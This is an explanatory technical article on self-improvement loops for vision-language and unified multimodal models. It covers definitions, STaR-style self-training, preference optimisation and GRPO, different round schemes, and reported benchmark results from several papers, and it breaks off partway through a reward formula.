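# Self-improvement loops in multimodal models: chaining rounds of generated data and training

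## What a self-improvement loop is and what it consists of

A multimodal model is an AI model that handles text together with images, video or sound. The most common kind, the vision-language model, takes images and text as input and writes text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. Unified multimodal models also generate images. In a self-improvement loop, a multimodal model produces or selects examples and is trained on them, and the new version then repeats the cycle.

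Developers want self-improvement loops mainly because good training data is expensive. Annotators have to look at each picture to write questions about it, and someone has to write out the reasoning if the model is to learn to reason about pictures. The usual alternative is to buy the text from a stronger commercial model. Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2026), in *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training*, note that 6,000 detailed image descriptions can cost more than $200. That is little for a large company, but the cost grows in proportion to the dataset. Most published loops are small, starting from open models with roughly 1 to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, also called weights) and running for two to ten rounds.

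A vision-language model usually joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connecting layer converts those into the form the language model uses to represent words, and the language model generates text from the combined input. The system is multimodal because it works on the picture directly. By the criterion in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026), a system that reads a web page only through its underlying code is text-only, even if the page is full of photographs. Because the language model has already learned a great deal about what people usually write, it can produce a likely-sounding answer while making little use of the picture.

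### The definition

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the first survey devoted to the subject, define self-improvement as a change of model:

m₁ = I(m₀, D)

Here m₀ is the seed model, the one from which the process starts. D is a multimodal dataset that the model itself has curated, and I stands for the training that turns m₀ into m₁. The two models differ in their weights. Self-refinement, by contrast, changes only a response:

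r₁ = R(r₀, c)

The first response is r₀, the context c might hold a criticism or the output of a tool, and r₁ is the revised response. Suppose a model counts two bicycles in a street photograph, receives a prompt to check, and corrects the count to three. That user has a better answer, but the next user who uploads the photograph uses the same model and may well get "two" again. If developers collect the corrected answers and train the model on them, refinement has supplied the data for self-improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes refinement from self-improvement by whether the response or the model changes, regardless of whether the criticism came from the model or from an outside tool.

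The formula doesn't guarantee that m₁ is better than m₀, even though I stands for "improvement". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that "better" only has a meaning relative to some evaluator. A model can score higher with one evaluator and lower with another.

Definitions also differ in which systems they include. Jiang requires a self-evolving agent's updates to last beyond the episode in which it made them, but accepts lessons written to memory without any change to the weights. Deng and colleagues exclude systems that update only their memory. Jiang is stricter in other respects. People must not intervene after the start, the experience must come from the current version of the agent, the cycle must repeat, and the agent must do at least one of the loop's jobs itself (choosing goals, supplying feedback or writing the updates). Deng and colleagues count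 a single round of training on self-generated data as self-improvement, though it doesn't meet Jiang's requirement that the cycle repeat.

### Self-training and STaR

The basic idea is older than multimodal models. In classical self-training, engineers train a classifier on a small labelled set, use it to label unlabelled examples, and retrain it on its highest-confidence labels. These machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels and are treated as correct during retraining.

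STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, applied the idea to the written reasoning of language models. It needs questions with known answers but no human explanations. For each question, the model writes a line of reasoning, or rationale, that ends with an answer. If the answer is right, the rationale goes into the training set. If it is wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a new rationale that leads to it. Training on the collected rationales produces a new model, which then answers the questions again.

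*Vision-Language Models Can Self-Improve Reasoning via Reflection* (2024) applied this approach to questions about images. Its method, R3V, sorts the model's rationales by whether the final answer was right and trains the model on the good ones, with additional exercises that use the mistakes. Methods of this kind all assume, as the R3V paper states, that rationales ending in correct answers are on the whole better than those that do not. The assumption is less secure for rationales written with STaR's hint, because a model that already has the answer can produce a rationale that looks right but keeps the flawed reasoning, as *See, Think, Learn* (2025) points out.

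### One round, followed through

Deng and colleagues divide self-improvement into modules for data collection, data organisation and model optimisation. One pass through all three is a round, which papers also call an "iteration" or "generation". Sharma and colleagues built a loop that illustrates each module, and ran it on models including the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. An example could start with a photograph of a kitchen table with four mugs on it, the question "How many mugs are there?" and the known answer, four.

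The loop starts by collecting data. The model receives the photograph and the question, with an instruction to write a caption of the image, then its reasoning, then a conclusion. Some other loops use plain random sampling, which is easy but wasteful because so many samples are discarded. Some developers also want bad answers, for training methods that learn by comparing good and bad answers, and they get them by giving the model a misleading prompt or a distorted image. However, a slightly distorted image sometimes yields a better answer than the clean one.

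Data organisation decides which responses go into D. A program compares the conclusion with the known answer. Nobody has written a correct caption, so for that part Sharma and colleagues rely on two outside tools. FG-CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, rates the caption, and text-recognition software checks that the caption reflects any writing in the picture. The pass marks shift according to how much of the image is text. For the mugs there are then three possibilities:

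- The caption passes and the conclusion is "four". The example goes into the training set.
- The caption passes but the conclusion is "three". The model gets its own caption back as extra context and reasons again, and the example survives only if the new conclusion is right.
- The caption mentions a teapot that is not there and fails. The loop drops the example, even if the conclusion is "four".

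The scores used in the caption check are probably better at detecting a missing teapot than at distinguishing three mugs from four, so the check removes some errors and misses others. The verifier is whatever the loop uses to decide whether an example is correct. It can be a known answer, a program, another model or the model itself.

Model optimisation is the training step. Sharma and colleagues start with only the examples that passed both checks at the first attempt and repeat the round until performance on held-out questions stops rising. They then add the rescued examples and repeat again. They report a gain of 16% over standard self-training in the best case. This comparison is useful because it measures the method against other loops, not only against an untrained seed.

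### How the weights change

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an input and a target response, and adjusts the weights to make each successive piece of the target more probable. For the photograph of the mugs, the target might be the caption, the reasoning and the word "four".

Training on filtered samples, often called rejection fine-tuning, uses the same calculation, but the targets are the model's own responses that passed the check. It is simple and works on a fixed dataset, but it discards every failed response, even though the model might have learned something from it.

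Preference optimisation uses the failures. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of responses to one input, a preferred response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, and minimises

−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))

averaged over the pairs. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the score s measures how much more probable a response has become under the new weights than under a frozen reference copy of the model. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. In a self-improvement loop both responses can come from the seed model: a right count and a wrong one, say. *From Perception to Cognition* (2025), a survey of visual reasoning, describes a method called BPO that manufactures the worse response by disturbing the image or inserting a logical error. A long run of DPO on one dataset has a known weakness, which is that the stored responses come to look less and less like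 what the changing model would now generate.

Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward needs no stored target. The model generates answers during training, a program gives each a reward (1 for "four" and 0 for anything else), and the update makes high-reward answers more probable. The reward can also be graded, so if the task is to draw a box around a mug, it can depend on how much the model's box overlaps the true one. GRPO, a widely used version, samples several answers to the same question and scores each against the rest of its group. It doesn't need the separate network that the older method, PPO, trains to estimate expected reward.

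The training method partly determines whether the loop is off-line or on-line. Filtered fine-tuning and ordinary DPO suit an off-line loop, in which developers generate and finalize the whole dataset before training on it. Reinforcement learning usually makes the loop on-line, meaning that the model generates the data during training, so each update changes the data that follow. In some designs, this includes the questions.

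### Repeating the data or repeating the model

Deng and colleagues give separate names to two procedures that can both be called "iterative." In iterative evolution, one unchanged model goes over the data several times. For example, the model describes a thousand photographs, a filter removes the poor descriptions, and the same model rewrites or extends the rest. Training happens after the data are good enough. The repeated passes make the data cleaner without improving the model that produces them.

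In recursive improvement, the model is trained between passes of data generation. The seed m₀ generates the dataset D₀, training on D₀ produces m₁, and m₁ then generates D₁. If m₁ can solve questions that m₀ could not, D₁ can contain solutions that D₀ could not. Errors can carry over too. If m₀ tends to describe nonexistent teapots on kitchen tables and the verifier misses them, m₁ learns this tendency and repeats the error in the captions in D₁. Gains and losses can compound only in the recursive procedure, and the losses can lead to model collapse, the degradation of successive generative models that train on their predecessors' output.

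Actual systems don't always fit this description neatly. Sharma and colleagues always use the newest model to generate the data, but they restart training from the original weights each round for stability and to avoid overfitting. Round three therefore benefits from round two only through the data. Online loops have no clear rounds, and Jiang treats each training step that draws fresh samples as its own small cycle.

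How much the loop can improve a model depends on the seed model. Deng and colleagues name some abilities that self-improvement can hardly add later: connecting words to the right parts of an image, reading text in photographs, following events through a video, and writing coherent reasoning. A seed model without them generates poor data, and the loop stalls or collapses.

### What pictures add to the problem

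A language model can write both the questions and the answers it trains on, but most vision-language models cannot make the images they train on. They can ask new questions about existing photographs or describe them at greater length, but if no photograph shows a half-hidden mug, the loop cannot supply one. They also cannot draw what they have described and compare the result with the original, which would be a natural way to check a caption.

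The other difficulty is that a fluent answer may not match the picture. Sharma and colleagues show this in rationales that STaR and R3V had accepted as training data. Some mentioned purple particles or a white jar that did not exist in the image. Others inferred a temperature from the shape and colour of the particles, which do not indicate temperature. Because the final answers were correct, a filter that checked only answers kept these rationales, and training then reinforced the invented details along with the answers. Text-only models also reach right answers by bad reasoning, but with images the reasoning can also be coherent and yet describe something that is not in the picture. Scores on reasoning tests may not reveal this problem, and Deng and colleagues found that methods that improve compositional reasoning can make a model worse at recognising fine detail or reading text.

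### How much the model does by itself

Few loops rely only on the model itself. Deng and colleagues place methods on a scale from L0 to L5 based on how much of the work people or outside models do.

| Level | Who makes and selects the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no self-improvement | People do all of it | Flamingo |
| L1, human-guided | The model generates responses and people choose among them | RLHF-V |
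| L2, peer improvement | Outside models supply the data, with minimal human effort | LLaVA |
| L3, hybrid | The model collects its own data but calls on outside tools or verifiers | CSR |
| L4, conditional | The model runs its own data loop, except that the images come from existing datasets | RLAIF-V with self-reward |
| L5, high | The model generates and selects both images and text | SUDER, UniRL |

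Moving from L4 to L5 requires the ability to make images, so only unified models can reach L5. The loop of Sharma and colleagues would be at L3, because it depends on FG-CLIP and text-recognition software and also uses human answers. The scale measures independence, not quality. An L3 loop with a reliable outside checker may well produce a better model than an L4 loop that relies on self-evaluation, which can repeat the biases and hallucinations it should catch. Even an L5 model starts from weights that depend heavily on human text and photographs.

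### Recursive self-improvement in the wider sense

Even at L5, people choose the task, write the code, run the experiments and judge the outcome. "Recursive self-improvement" often refers to a much larger process in which AI systems do that work too, and so carry out the research that produces their successors. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's later definition, under which a system must increase its capacity to improve and not just its performance. Training on self-made data is at most one part of this process. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists it alongside better code and hardware designs and the division of labour among many agents. Its example is AlphaZero, which trained on self-made data to reach superhuman chess and Go while its own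 design stayed fixed. The wider process is partly under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, but that no system can yet design and develop its successor autonomously. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, with people still setting the priorities. The image loops are more limited, since the training recipe and the verifier usually stay as their designers left them and only the model and its data change. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed external evaluator "bounded", and nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey are of that kind.

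## Running a loop in separate rounds, and choosing what each round passes on

Because an off-line loop finishes each dataset before training on it, developers can read the examples, count them and remove bad ones before any weights change. They can also reuse the finished dataset to train other models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a seed model and a pool of images. Add questions and known answers if the verifier needs them.
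2. Sample outputs from the model, usually several for each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Filter the outputs, rewrite them, or do both.
4. Train on what remains.
5. Test the new model on held-out questions and return to step 2.

*Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes M-STAR, a loop in which the model writes 16 answers to each question and a program keeps those that match the known answer. If all 16 are wrong, the question contributes nothing to that round. The program can only keep answers that the model can produce, so the loop depends heavily on the model it starts with.

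### What the seed must already do

In their survey, Deng and colleagues use the term "capability floors" for the abilities a model needs for the loop to work. A model that cannot connect words to the right parts of a picture writes captions that include objects that are not there. A model that cannot read text in photographs rarely answers questions about signs or charts correctly. A model that cannot reason coherently may still guess the right answer and pass an answer check. The loop stalls when too few usable examples remain, or collapses when the model trains on bad ones.

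Developers can sometimes supply a missing ability before the loop starts. Many seed models give answers without any reasoning, so Liu and colleagues added a warm-up stage that taught them to write it out. For MiniCPM-V-2.5, an 8-billion-parameter model, the warm-up raised accuracy on 750 held-out questions similar to the training data from 13.6% to 38.8%. The loop then raised it to about 45%, so most of the improvement came from the warm-up. On MathVista, a separate benchmark of mathematical questions about figures and photographs, the warm-up made almost no difference (52.4% to 52.6%), but accuracy reached 59.5% after the complete loop.

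A successful warm-up does not guarantee that the loop will add much. The 2-billion-parameter InternVL2 gained the most from warm-up, which raised its average over five benchmarks from 26.2 to 52.8. The loop then added only 0.5 points, and the model's scores on two of the benchmarks fell slightly. The loop added 3.9 points to each of the warmed-up 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

Other models can also supply a missing ability during the loop. Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models*, trained a model with little or no data on reading text and put it in a group with three models that could read. All four answered the same questions, rated one another's answers and trained on the results. The weak model got better at reading, and its scores on general knowledge and other tasks also rose. The correct readings came from the other models, so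 this doesn't show that a model can overcome a missing ability alone.

Training a model on another model's reasoning can lower its scores at first. In *OpenVLThinker*, Deng, Bansal and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach long, self-checking reasoning to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They had a smaller model caption the images and gave the captions to a text-only reasoning model, which wrote up to four solutions per question, and they kept the shortest correct one. Training on these solutions cut the seed model's MathVista score from 68.5% to 48.4%. The captions had left out details, and the vision-language model copied the repeated second thoughts in the text-only model's reasoning. Cutting the text after phrases such as "But wait" from the solutions brought the score back to 62.5%, and the loop started from this model, still six points below the original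 seed.

The survey by Deng and colleagues finds that stronger seed models usually improve less in relative terms, although their gains are steadier across benchmarks and the final models are better.

### Four ways to start the next round

After the first round there are two models, the original and the new one, and developers must decide what to use each one for. Let m₀ be the seed, mₜ the model after t rounds, and D(m) a dataset that model m has generated. The expression "m₀ + D(m₁) → m₂" means that training the weights of m₀ on data from m₁ produces m₂. In scheme (c), R stands for the data recipe, which includes the prompts, the mix of topics and the filter settings. In scheme (d), the model after the semicolon does the filtering.

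| Scheme | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Continue training the latest weights | m₀ + D(m₀) → m₁ | m₁ + D(m₁) → m₂ | m₂ + D(m₂) → m₃ |
| (b) Retrain the original weights on the latest model's data | m₀ + D(m₀) → m₁ | m₀ + D(m₁) → m₂ | m₀ + D(m₂) → m₃ |
| (c) Retrain the original weights and pass on only the recipe | m₀ + D(m₀, R₁) → m₁ | m₀ + D(m₀, R₂) → m₂ | m₀ + D(m₀, R₃) → m₃ |
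| (d) Generate with the latest model and filter with the original | m₀ + D(m₀; m₀) → m₁ | m₁ + D(m₁; m₀) → m₂ | m₂ + D(m₂; m₀) → m₃ |

Scheme (a) compounds both gains and errors more directly than the other schemes. Suppose that m₁ tends to hallucinate teapots on kitchen tables. This error can reach m₂ through both the weights and the captions that m₁ writes, and even a perfect filter blocks only the second route. But round two also starts with all of m₁'s skills, so the new dataset can be small and focus on what the model still gets wrong.

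Under scheme (b), m₂ does not inherit m₁'s weights, so a teapot can reach it only in a caption that passes the filter. m₂ is also only one training run away from the original. However, D(m₁) has to cover everything worth keeping from m₁. If m₁ learned to read bus timetables and the new dataset contains none, m₂ will lack that skill. The dataset therefore usually has to be broader than under (a), so each round takes more resources.

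Under scheme (c), no model trains on the output of a model that was trained on generated data, so errors of this kind cannot accumulate. Developers might find that m₁ is weak on charts, for example, and have m₀ generate more chart questions. The recipe is short enough to read and can be applied to a different seed. But m₁'s new solutions never enter the data, and the loop cannot go beyond what m₀ can produce with better instructions. The recipe can also overfit to the test developers use to revise it.

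Scheme (d) uses m₀ as the filter in every round to keep the standard for acceptance fixed, because a filter that changes with the generator may come to accept the generator's new tendencies. But m₀ also keeps its original blind spots, and it may reject a correct example because the question is too hard for it. Developers have to run two models and still choose which weights to train. The table shows (d) with the latest weights, but the original filter would also work with a restart.

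STaR and several of its successors restart from the original weights each round because their developers found that this reduced overfitting. Liu and colleagues compared restarting directly with continuing from the previous round's weights, using the same questions and the same check against known answers. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the two schemes tied at 42.3% on the familiar kind of question, and continuing was ahead on MathVista, at 55.7% against 55.1%. With the two smaller models, restarting was ahead by 0.3 and 0.4 points. These differences are too small and inconsistent to favour either scheme.

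The optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages of its past adjustments and follows a schedule for the size of its steps. Most loops reset both at the start of a round. Carrying both over along with the latest weights made a larger difference in Liu and colleagues' experiments, raising the MathVista score to 56.7%. They then shortened the rounds, so that the model answered only a quarter of the 180,000 questions before each bout of training, and the score reached 57.2%. In long rounds, the model trains on answers it would no longer give. But very short rounds made training unstable, and with rounds of about 11,000 questions the score on the familiar questions fell from 43.1% to 41.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers scored higher than any of these on the familiar questions, at 44.3%, but lower on MathVista, at 54.8%.

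Real systems also combine the schemes with repeated data cleaning inside a round. The survey by Deng and colleagues classifies C2-Evo, a 2025 system for visual reasoning, as both a loop that refines a dataset and one that upgrades the model that generates it.

### Loops that restart

OpenVLThinker restarts training from the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B weights in every round. Each round starts with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The resulting model writes the solutions for the next round's fine-tuning, and a program checks them against known answers.

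On MathVista, the seed model scored 68.5%. The model scored 62.5% after fine-tuning in the first round and 65.6% at the end of that round. In the second round, it reached 66.1% after fine-tuning and 69.4% after reinforcement learning. A third round raised the score to 70.2%, 1.7 points above the seed. Since fine-tuning started from identical weights each time, the better fine-tuning result in round two must come from the data. The second round used 5,000 examples instead of 25,000, covered more sources, and used examples written by a model that could see the images. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

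Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *VILA²*, restarted from further back. Their seed had learned from web photographs with very short captions. It wrote long descriptions of the same photographs, and the team then built the next model from a language model and an image encoder that had never been trained together. No multimodal weights passed from one round to the next. The models are old now, but the team ran the loop until it stopped helping and published the score of every round:

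| Round | Average words per caption | VQAv2 (general questions) | TextVQA (text in images) | MMMU (university subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, web captions | 11.9 | 79.6 | 61.6 | 33.8 |
| 1 | 101.2 | 80.0 | 62.5 | 35.8 |
| 2 | 117.1 | 80.8 | 63.5 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 126.8 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 125.9 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 35.0 |

Fang and colleagues describe this as three rounds of improvement followed by saturation in the fourth. On these three benchmarks, nearly all of the gain came in the first two rounds. Other tests give more support for the third. Accuracy on a set of true-or-false statements about spatial relations rose from 76.8% to 77.4%, and human judges preferred later captions to those of round two in 55.6% of comparisons. They preferred later captions to those of round three in only 48.3% of comparisons, which is close to a tie given that there were 11 judges and 200 images.

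Extra training alone does not explain the gains. An additional pass over the original captions moved the seed model's MMMU score from 33.8 to 33.9, while one round of training on new captions raised it to 35.8.

The recipe also mattered. When the prompt asked the seed to describe each image briefly, the new captions were still five times as long as the originals, yet MMMU fell to 33.1. When the same model described the same images with prompts that asked for detail, MMMU was between 34.4 and 34.7. This difference is nearly as large as the one between the seed and the first round, and a loop of type (c) could carry it forward without passing on any model output.

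After the loop saturated, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the third-round model on a million conversations about spatial relations, built from datasets of three-dimensional scenes. This specialist model captioned the photographs again, and a fresh model trained on its captions reached 36.8 on MMMU and 65.0 on TextVQA. Since the photographs were the same, the new captions must have contained something that the general descriptions had missed, but it came from the three-dimensional data, which was outside the loop.

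The team estimated that captioning cost $0.12 per thousand images, compared with $36 for human workers. This estimate excludes retraining, which is the larger expense in a loop that rebuilds the model each round. To keep retraining manageable, the team ran the round-by-round comparison on 5% of the pretraining data.

### Loops that continue from the latest weights

Panel of Peers, a method by Hernandez and colleagues, trains three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters side by side. They share an image encoder but have different language models: Mistral, Vicuna and Llama 3. For each question, every model writes 15 answers, and all three rate each of the 45 answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and coherence. The method scales the ratings to between 0 and 1 and averages them for each answer. If the best answer scores at least 0.85 and the worst is far enough below it, the two become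 a preference pair. Each round yields about 300,000 pairs, and each model trains on them, starting from its own latest weights.

The Vicuna model's average over 15 benchmarks rose from 48.0 to 53.1, 55.9 and 56.7 in three rounds, gains of 5.1, 2.8 and 0.8 points. The other two models followed a similar pattern, and Hernandez and colleagues report that progress seems to level off after the third round. Not every benchmark improved overall. On RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, Vicuna rose from 54.8 to 59.8 in the first round but fell to 53.0 by the third, below its starting score. Roughly half of Vicuna's total gain came from four benchmarks whose training questions were in the pool. The loop did not use the answers to those questions, but the models still got a lot of practice on the kinds of problems those benchmarks test.

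Fine-tuning the same Vicuna model on the datasets' own answers to 900,000 questions gave an average score of 54.0, about three points lower than the loop, which supports the method. The datasets' answers are often short and noisy, which may be why the models' longer answers were more useful. Collecting the generated pairs took about 80 hours on eight processors, and training took about 10 hours per model, so faster training would have saved little time.

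A single model can also check its own examples. In *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with LLaVA-1.5, which wrote poor questions. They fine-tuned it on its original training data with parts hidden, so that it learned to write a question for a given answer, an answer for a given question, or both from the image alone. GPT-4o rated 85% of the resulting question-and-answer pairs as correct, compared with 74% of the pairs the unmodified model wrote when prompted.

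The filter uses the same exercises. The model writes a question Q and an answer A about a new image. It then answers Q without seeing A, which gives A′, and guesses the question from A without seeing Q, which gives Q′. The consistency score is

S = √(sim(Q, Q′) × sim(A, A′))

where sim measures how similar two texts are. For multiple-choice answers it checks for an exact match, and for boxes drawn around objects it measures their overlap. Because the two similarities are multiplied, a pair needs both to be high. "How many mugs are on the table?" with the answer "There are four mugs on the table" would probably do well. The bare answer "four" would do worse, because it fits too many questions. A model that always miscounts the mugs in the same way would still pass, so the score detects unstable answers better than consistent mistakes.

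Deng, Chen and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 20% of the data from a million images, added it to the original 665,000 training examples and fine-tuned the model. They then used the fine-tuned model as the base for a second round with new images. The score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of mixed visual skills, rose from 30.5 to 33.1 and then to 33.9. On GQA, which tests reasoning about scenes, it rose from 62.0 to 63.35 and then fell slightly to 63.25. The team suspects that the model can extract only limited information from unlabelled images, and that it extracts most of this in the first round. They had also run out of images by the end of the second round. The first round raised the training compute from 56 to 96 GPU-hours.

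The 20% threshold mattered. The MM-Vet score was only 30.7 without any filtering, and 30.4 with the lowest-scoring 20%, which was no better than the seed. GPT-4o rated 85.3% of the accepted pairs and 59.9% of the rejected ones as correct. The gap was much smaller for human volunteers, at 89% of accepted pairs and 83% of rejected ones, so the filter may be removing many pairs that people would consider fine.

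*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improves a judge, a model that looks at an image, a question and two answers, explains its reasoning and picks the better answer. The training pairs come from the unmodified base model, Llama-3.2-11B. For captions, the base model writes a description and then a version with deliberate errors, such as a different number or colour. For questions with short answers, it responds 16 times, and the most common answer is paired with a randomly chosen different one. Each pair therefore has an expected verdict without human labelling.

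In each round, the current judge assesses the pairs in both orders. The loop keeps the judge's reasoning only if it chose the expected answer both times, which removes verdicts that depend on which answer came first. The previous judge then trains on this reasoning. The proportion of data kept rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round, so the judge produced more training data as it improved. This filter favours pairs that are already easy for the judge, which can leave too few hard ones in the training data.

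On VL-RewardBench, a test of such judges, accuracy went from 0.383 for the seed model to 0.452, 0.521, 0.488 and 0.538 over four rounds. The final score is about level with the 0.539 of Llama-3.2-90B, a model eight times as large. It is still modest, because guessing between two answers would give about 0.5, so the judge went from well below chance to slightly above it. The drop in round three came mostly from detecting invented details, where accuracy fell from 0.529 to 0.426 before recovering to 0.514.

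Scores on a second benchmark rose less, from 0.499 to 0.539, and barely changed on its safety portion (0.317 to 0.329). Lin and colleagues point out that they never asked the base model for harmful or biased answers, so the judge had no examples of them to learn from. Continuing from the latest weights preserved what the judge had learned, but could not teach it about kinds of error that the fixed generator did not produce.

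### Keeping the original model as the filter

The *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* does the reverse, changing the generator and keeping the filter fixed. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that asks better questions about images. By default, a vision-language model tends to ask about the most obvious object, and training it on its own questions can strengthen that tendency.

In each round, the latest model mₜ proposes several questions per image, using prompts that ask for types such as comparisons and spatial relations. The original model m₀ rewrites each question to make it harder and answers the new version. It then compares the two versions and keeps the new one only if the image contains the answer and the question is harder. mₜ then trains on 10,000 of these examples in two formats. In one, it sees an image and writes a question and answer, and in the other it sees the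 image and question and writes only the answer.

Liang and colleagues ran two rounds on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 scored the questions for how much searching and reasoning they required, and a separate program measured their variety. The 3-billion-parameter model's combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.45 after the first round and 0.50 after the second. The other two models also improved most in the first round. The models' ability to answer questions stayed almost the same or rose a little, with the smallest model's average accuracy going from 60.5% to 62.6%. This gain seems to come from the second format, because when the smallest model trained only on writing questions, its answering accuracy after one round was 60.5% instead of 62.3%.

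Liang and colleagues separately tested whether harder questions make better training data. They had GPT-5.4 answer questions written by the untrained 3-billion-parameter model and by the improved one, then trained a model on each set. The model trained on the improved model's questions averaged 63.3% accuracy, against 61.9% for the other. Most of the difference came from one benchmark on three-dimensional scenes.

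Rewriting and filtering both helped. After one round without either, the smallest model scored 0.35 for its questions, and their variety was slightly lower than before training. Rewriting raised the score to 0.40, and filtering raised it to 0.45. Liang and colleagues used m₀ for these steps so that one model would not both propose and refine the questions. The main experiments don't establish that m₀ is the right choice, because they include no version in which mₜ does the filtering. They also ran for only two rounds, so mₜ was never much more capable than m₀. A fixed filter would become a disadvantage in later rounds, when mₜ could generate good questions that m₀ cannot answer.

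### Replacing old data or adding to them

Each round can also either replace the data from earlier rounds or add to it. Replacing it keeps the training set small and close to what the latest model can do. Adding to it preserves topics that the latest model no longer writes about, but also the mistakes of weaker models. If training continues from the latest model, discarded examples still have some influence through its weights, although this may fade. If training restarts instead, they can influence the new model only through the model that wrote the new data.

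Accumulating data across rounds requires more training when each round restarts. If three rounds each generate 10,000 examples and each round's data replaces the last, the model trains on 30,000 examples in total. If each round restarts and uses all the data so far, the total is 10,000 + 20,000 + 30,000, or 60,000.

The evidence for keeping original data is better than the evidence for keeping generated data. When Fang and colleagues trained on the new captions alone, the score on POPE, a test for invented objects, fell from 84.2 to 81.0. When they trained on the new and old captions together, it rose to 85.0. The new captions can leave out information that the old ones contain. In one example, the web caption of a photograph names Boris Johnson, riding on the street, while the model's captions mention his clothes, the buildings and the passers-by, but call him only "a man". The model's captions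 also describe his jacket as blue in the first round, grey in the second and black in the third.

Replay data are original or general data that developers mix into a round to protect existing abilities. The 665,000 examples in the triangular-consistency loop serve this purpose, since the 200,000 generated ones cover only the questions the model produced. However, when the training budget is fixed, replay data can displace better examples. Liang and colleagues compared sets of 10,000 examples based on the same images. Their generated questions gave an average answering accuracy of 62.3%, a mixture of these with the images' original annotations gave 61.3%, and the original annotations alone gave 57.5%, below the model's 60.5% before this training. Those annotations came from a specialised dataset for spatial questions, so they protected general abilities poorly. Over many rounds, original data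 also keep part of the training set tied to real images and human text while the generated part changes, which affects whether successive models collapse.

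## Running an on-line loop, where training shapes the data it collects

In an off-line loop, developers can remove captions that mention objects missing from the image before the model trains on them. An on-line loop has no pause for this, because the model generates its data as it trains.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to perform well on a fixed dataset D. In an on-line loop, the examples come from a distribution p_θ that depends on the weights, so each update changes both the model's performance on the current examples and the examples it trains on next. Suppose a model writes questions about photographs, and a counting question happens to earn a high reward. The update makes counting questions more probable, so the next batch contains more of them, and some of these earn high rewards too. Without anyone intending it, the loop may collect little besides counting questions after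 a few dozen updates.

The reward therefore does much of what prompts and filters do in an off-line loop. Its flaws matter more than a filter's because they train the model to produce more bad examples, rather than just letting some through.

### How GRPO updates a model

Most on-line loops train with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which scores each answer to a question against the others in its group. If the G answers in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the score of answer i, called its advantage, is

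Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

Here std is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If six answers are right instead, each has an advantage of only about +0.6, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

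GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. For each answer, training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) × A)

where clip keeps ρ within the stated range. With δ = 0.2, a good answer brings no further benefit once it is 20% more probable than when the model wrote it. Many versions also penalise the model for moving away from a frozen reference copy.

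If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens when a question is so easy that every answer is right, or so hard that every answer is wrong. A loop that generates its own questions therefore needs ones that the model gets right only some of the time, and which questions those are changes as the model improves.

### One round on unlabelled images

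R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025 for text-only models, trains two copies of a model against each other. The questioner writes problems and the solver answers them. No human questions or answers are needed, because the solver's most common answer serves as the correct one. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, adapted the procedure to photographs, charts and other images. One round has five steps:

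1. The questioner looks at an image and writes eight questions about it.
2. The solver, whose weights stay frozen, answers each question several times. The share of answers that agree with the most common one is the self-consistency c.
3. GRPO trains the questioner, with higher rewards for questions that have c close to 0.5. This phase lasts 20 update steps for a 3-billion-parameter model and 10 for a 7-billion-parameter one.
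4. The questioner's weights are now frozen, and it writes a new pool of questions. The solver answers each one several times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The loop keeps questions with c between 0.25 and 0.75.
5. GRPO trains the solver on these questions for as many steps as the questioner had. An answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

The reward in step 3 is

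max(0, 1 − 2|c − ½| − λ|C|/G)

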